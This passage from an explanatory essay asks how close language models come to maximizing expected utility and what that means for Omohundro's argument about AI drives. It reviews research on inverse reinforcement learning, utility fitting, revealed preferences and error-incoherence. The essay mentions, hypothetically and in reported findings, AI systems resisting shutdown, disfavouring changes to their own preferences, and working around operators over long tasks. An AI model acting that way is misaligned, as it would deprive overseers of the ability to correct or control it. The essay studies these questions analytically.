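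Simon's argument needed this kind of error bound, because engineers can check the model one step at a time before relying on its long-range predictions. But the second term grows with the square of 1/(1 − d). At d = 0.999, the same q allows an error of 999 out of a possible 1,000, so the bound rules out almost nothing.

Learning by imitation has a similar problem. In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell studied a learner that copies an expert and makes a mistake with probability ε in situations the expert encounters. A single mistake can take the learner into a situation the expert never encountered, which it hasn't been trained to handle. If the loss at each step is at most 1, the learner's expected loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by as much as about εT². The excess would be εT if each mistake affected only its own step. The table shows how many steps go wrong on average if ε is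 0.1 percent.

| Steps | Learner recovers at once | Learner never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |

In 2011, Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy. The learner acts, the expert says what she would have done in the situations it reached, and the learner adds her answers to its training data. Its shortfall relative to the expert then grows only in proportion to T, as long as mistakes are recoverable.

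A system that is close to a maximizer over ten steps may be far from one over a thousand. The robot in Omohundro's argument has to carry out long plans, so applying the argument requires a system that stays close to a maximizer over many steps.

### Inferring goals from conduct

All these bounds take the utility function as given. An engineer who doesn't know it can try to infer it from the agent's behavior, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers mostly use it to learn what people want, so that AI systems can pursue that. The method requires assuming a model of how the agent's goals lead to its behavior, such as exact maximization or the Boltzmann rule. It therefore depends on Simon's principle in reverse, that a nearly correct model of how someone chooses should give a nearly correct account of what she wants.

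An approximately correct model of human behaviour may not yield an approximately correct estimate of the reward a person is pursuing. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) constructed small biases in behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also found assumptions, which they consider reasonable, under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Their tests with simulated and human data supported this analysis.

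A choice between two options shows how both results are possible. Under the Boltzmann rule, if an agent chooses the first option with probability p, the difference in utility between the two is T × ln(p/(1 − p)). If T is 1 and the agent chooses the first option 99.9 percent of the time, an observer infers a difference of 6.9. If a slight bias raises this to 99.99 percent, the observer infers 9.2, and as p approaches 1 the inferred difference grows without limit. But as long as p stays between 10 and 90 percent, a change of one percentage point moves the inferred difference by at most about 0.11. The observer can therefore infer strength of preference more reliably from choices that the agent sometimes makes differently.

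The kind of mistake in the model also matters. If an observer assumes that T is 1 when it is 2, she infers utility differences that are half their true size. This doesn't affect her predictions of what the agent would think best, because halving every utility leaves the ranking of options, and even of gambles, unchanged.

A mistake about how far ahead the agent looks can be much worse. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person moving across a grid who looks at most four steps ahead. She goes to a nearby reward because she doesn't see a distant one. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann rule concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one, which may be quite wrong. In the paper's experiments, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality impaired the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. Irrationality sometimes improved the inference when the observer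 knew what kind it was.

The assumed discount factor can have a similar effect. Suppose an agent takes 1 unit of reward now when it could have waited 100 steps for a different reward. If the factor is 0.99, the other reward must be worth less than about 2.7 units, but if the factor is 0.9, it could be worth almost 38,000.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate set out to find exactly which mistakes each of the standard models can tolerate, in order to learn how much of the error researchers have to remove. Simon's "sufficiently" raises the same question in another setting. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they allowed the inferred reward to be wrong by a set amount and asked how far the agent could then depart from the model. They concluded that very mild departures can lead to very large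 errors. This is a more pessimistic conclusion than that of Hong and colleagues, whose guarantee depends on their additional assumptions.

An agent's behavior may fit several reward functions, even if we have a perfectly accurate model of how the agent chooses. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers this problem together with errors in the model. Suppose one chess robot values all the games it will ever win and another values only the game it is playing. They may make exactly the same moves in ordinary play, so an engineer who has watched thousands of their games can't tell which one would resist a permanent shutdown.

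## How close present AI systems are to expected-utility maximization

Simon's principle lets us extend theorems about expected-utility maximizers to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, only if the models come close to maximizing expected utility. The engineer with the two chess robots could only watch them play, but researchers can also give a language model thousands of choices and check whether any utility function fits its answers. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how close models come in several ways, and the measures support quite different predictions.

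### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%." They showed each of 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each one. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked only about the pairs likely to be most informative.

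They then fitted a utility function to the answers. To allow for a model that doesn't always answer the same way, they assumed that the utility of each outcome varies along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses outcome 1 over outcome 2 is then

Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₁² + σ₂²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose both variances are 0.5. If a kayak's mean utility is 1 higher than a parrot's, the model should choose the kayak 84 percent of the time. If it is 2 higher, the figure is 98 percent.

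Mazeika and colleagues checked the result in three ways:

- **Transitivity.** They picked three outcomes at random and looked for a cycle like the one among Omohundro's three cities. A model that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The largest models did so less than 1 percent of the time.
- **Prediction.** They used the fitted utilities to predict choices that they had left out of the fit. Accuracy rose steadily with the size of the model.
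- **Lotteries.** They compared the utility of a gamble, as the model's choices revealed it, with the average utility of its possible outcomes. The average error shrank as models became more capable.

The error also shrank when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, such as when it valued a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election based on the values it gave individual candidates.

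Of the three checks, only the lottery check bears on expected utility specifically. It is also the most fragile, because a ranking fixes only the order of the outcomes. The distances between them are inferred from how often the model's answers vary, so they depend on the assumption about bell curves. The error may also still be too large for a given purpose, even if it is shrinking.

The models in that study date from early 2025 or before. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They asked the models about policies and about saving the lives of various animals and of people of various religions and nationalities. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting, and the lowest figure for any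 model and topic was 88.9 percent.

These checks measure how consistent a model's choices are, and they justify predicting how the same model will answer more questions of the same kind. A later version of *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (2022) cites a result by Chambers and Echenique that supports a slightly stronger conclusion. They showed that if an economic model nearly satisfies the axioms of choice, it is described by some utility function close to one that fits exactly. This is a kind of continuity in the utility function, but it doesn't establish which outcomes have high utility.

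Omohundro's argument depends heavily on what the utility function rewards. Mazeika and colleagues asked models about futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models tended to rate these futures lower the more drastic the reversal was, as Omohundro would have expected. But larger models were also more averse to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power. Mazeika and colleagues note that the result about reversed preferences doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

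### Wording, order and forced answers

Language models often favour an option because of where it appears in the question. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) found large biases of this kind in several of the 20 models they tested. If a model always answers "A", averaging its answers over both orders makes it look indifferent between the two outcomes. That describes its preferences reasonably well but doesn't predict that its next answer will be "A".

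Wording seems to matter less, at least in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the two models for which Mazeika and colleagues reported detailed checks. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them, relabelled the options "Red" and "Blue", and placed the questions after long stretches of unrelated software work. The fitted utilities stayed highly correlated throughout. This may not hold for newer models, which companies train differently.

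A more serious problem is that the questions force the model to choose. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o compared lives on a scale. The model ranked some nationalities above others when the scale had no neutral midpoint, but consistently valued all the lives equally when it had one. A prediction that the model would sacrifice Americans for Japanese people therefore depends on whether it can decline to choose.

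Consistent choices are also weak evidence of a strong preference. Someone who always takes tea over coffee might not pay a cent extra for it, but the fitting procedure would place the two drinks far apart in utility because her choice never varies. The fitted distance is therefore not the margin needed for the bound s/m. To find that margin, researchers have to vary the amounts on offer, as Mazeika and colleagues did with numbers of lives.

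Models may be much less consistent about amounts than about rankings. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied models that estimate what a person would pay for things. Suppose a model estimates that a customer would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock. She should be willing to swap the lamp for the clock plus $10. If the model estimates that she would want the clock plus $15, its three estimates contradict one another, even though it ranks the lamp above the clock every time. Ford and colleagues concluded that a single utility function can't faithfully summarize such judgments. Because the judgments were about what somebody else wants, they are weaker evidence about any preferences of the model's own.

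### From answers to actions

Mazeika and colleagues mostly studied stated preferences, since the outcomes the models chose between were hypothetical. They also asked questions that a model could answer in its own words, such as which painting it would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

This measures how closely a model's behavior resembles that of an expected-utility maximizer, and it supports a prediction about what the model will probably say when it isn't choosing between "A" and "B". It doesn't measure how far the model falls short in the other cases, where it may have named something almost as good by its own ranking or something far worse. The example of the baker with three places for her stall showed how much that difference matters.

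*Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the general principles that models state with their choices in concrete scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that a model deciding whether to divert an imaginary trolley is still only answering a question.

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the fitted utilities affect how well a model performs. They asked their seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that it was entering a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. A panel of other language models then compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake.

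| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| Harmful cause against no sponsor | 40.5% |

The first figure is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. An agent that maximized the fitted utility function, and believed in the sponsor, would have worked harder for the outcomes it ranked highly. The second figure rules out the possibility that the models were already doing their best. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but the third figure suggests that they didn't simply ignore the consequences of their entries.

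So a 94 percent fit on forced choices did not support even a rough prediction about effort. Preferences may predict other behaviour better. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but that the effects of preferences on performance were mixed or absent.

### Choosing work, budgets and gambles

Wang and colleagues made the choices more consequential by having each model do the task it picked. Their 20 models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures from Fahrenheit to Celsius, or writing 20 or 40 crossword clues. They chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, after allowing for the length of the output.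 The difference was larger for more capable models.

In two other experiments, models chose between Quora questions and between tasks from real occupations. On the Quora questions, cycles became rarer as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. When Wang and colleagues left out the six models with the strongest position biases, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On the occupational tasks, the same exclusion left no significant trend.

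Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all 20 models, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. They are right if the concern is that someone could exploit the model. The filtered results are weaker, but they seem more relevant to whether more capable models have better-ordered preferences about the work itself. The experiments support predictions about which of two similar tasks a model will pick, but not about what it would do to get the task it prefers.

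*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) had earlier applied economists' tests of budget choices to a language model, scoring GPT on Afriat's index over 25 decisions in each of several domains. Mazeika and colleagues list it among studies in which language models acted rationally in small, constrained tasks. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the GPT models of 2023 are several generations old.

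*Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends using the same index to evaluate models and to train them, by penalizing scores below 1. It also warns that a model can score 1 even though its choices contradict one another, if an option it passed up cost exactly as much as the one it chose. In that case, shrinking the budgets very slightly removes the contradiction. A model with truly consistent choices might still violate expected utility, as many participants did in the experiments that Echenique and colleagues analysed.

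Choices between gambles test expected utility more directly. According to Wang and colleagues, Buchanan and Foster found in 2026 that all the models they tested avoided risk in economic settings, but to very different degrees. Avoiding risk is compatible with maximizing expected utility, so this finding doesn't count against the theory. But because the degrees differ so much, an economist can't apply a prediction about one model's gambles to another model.

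*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) infers models' trade-offs from their choices among actions with uncertain results. The inferred preferences described the models' later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did. Wang and colleagues summarize the same work as finding only moderate internal coherence. The method resembles what Simon recommended for studying businessmen. The inferred preferences are specific to the task and can be used to predict further decisions in it.

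### The consistent and variable parts of error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model that fails will fail in the same way each time. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should miss the intended result consistently. One that is merely a "hot mess" should miss it in various directions. To separate the two, they used a standard formula from statistics:

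error = bias² + variance

The bias is the gap between the system's average answer and the right one, and the variance is the spread of its answers around that average. Suppose the best number of trays for our baker is 10, and we repeatedly ask four systems how many she should bake. Each system has two answers, which it gives equally often.

| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error | Variable share |
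|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| 8 and 12 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 10 and 14 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 9.9 and 10.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last column error-incoherence. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a similar split based on the probabilities a model gives to each answer.

The experiments included Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, questions about AI risk, and SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software through a series of actions and automatic tests check the result. In all of these, inconsistency between attempts made up a larger share of the error when models had reasoned longer or taken more actions.

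Harder questions take longer to answer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts of above-average length had a larger variable share than shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate. But *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the models. A short plausible argument may support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can support almost any.

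The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on every group of general-knowledge questions. As size increased, the share of their error due to variance fell on easy questions and rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks got larger, their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

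This fits the earlier result that the mistakes of a learner that copies an expert can build up over a long task. Hägele and colleagues point out that variance usually accumulates unless something corrects it. When they averaged several of o4-mini's answers to a question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. An agent can't use this kind of averaging to correct an action it has already taken and can't undo, such as deleting a file.

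In *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM criticized both the measure and the conclusions of the research, which came from Anthropic's fellowship programme. He argued that the variable share doesn't measure how large either part of the error is. In the last row of the table, for example, the most accurate of the four systems counts as completely incoherent. He also complained that the paper emphasizes the cases in which larger models were more incoherent, when in most experiments size made no difference or made models more coherent. A small model may also keep getting a question wrong because it lacks the ability to answer it, not because it has a different goal.

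In the discussion below the post, Hägele's co-authors conceded that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they had measured, and that some of their writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" where the conference version uses "incoherence". The co-authors stood by the finding about length and argued that variable failures would still be safer than consistent ones, because a model's bad behaviour would not serve the same goal from one run to the next unless its training had rewarded a bad goal.

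Another commenter noted that playing a game well can require varying one's moves, as in rock-paper-scissors. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that incoherence covers several kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. If so, an engineer can't tell from a single score which remedy to try.

The measure captures how closely a model's behavior matches a standard that the researchers set, such as the right answer or a repair that passes every test. The total error is roughly how far the model falls short of that standard, whatever its own utility function, if it has one. The share of the error that varies between attempts supports a narrower prediction. When one of these models fails at a long task, its next attempt is likely to go wrong in a different way, so an operator can learn less from a single failure about what the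 system will do next.

To assess Omohundro's argument, we would want the same measurements over much longer tasks, in which an agent has time to acquire resources or work around its operators. Wang and colleagues cut off each occupational task after 300 tokens, a few paragraphs of text, without warning the model. They also let models use a computer freely, but for at most ten turns. Sonnet 4, the newest Claude model in the main comparisons by Hägele and colleagues, came out in 2025. None of the studies described here includes the flagship models that the leading companies released in late summer and autumn of 2026.
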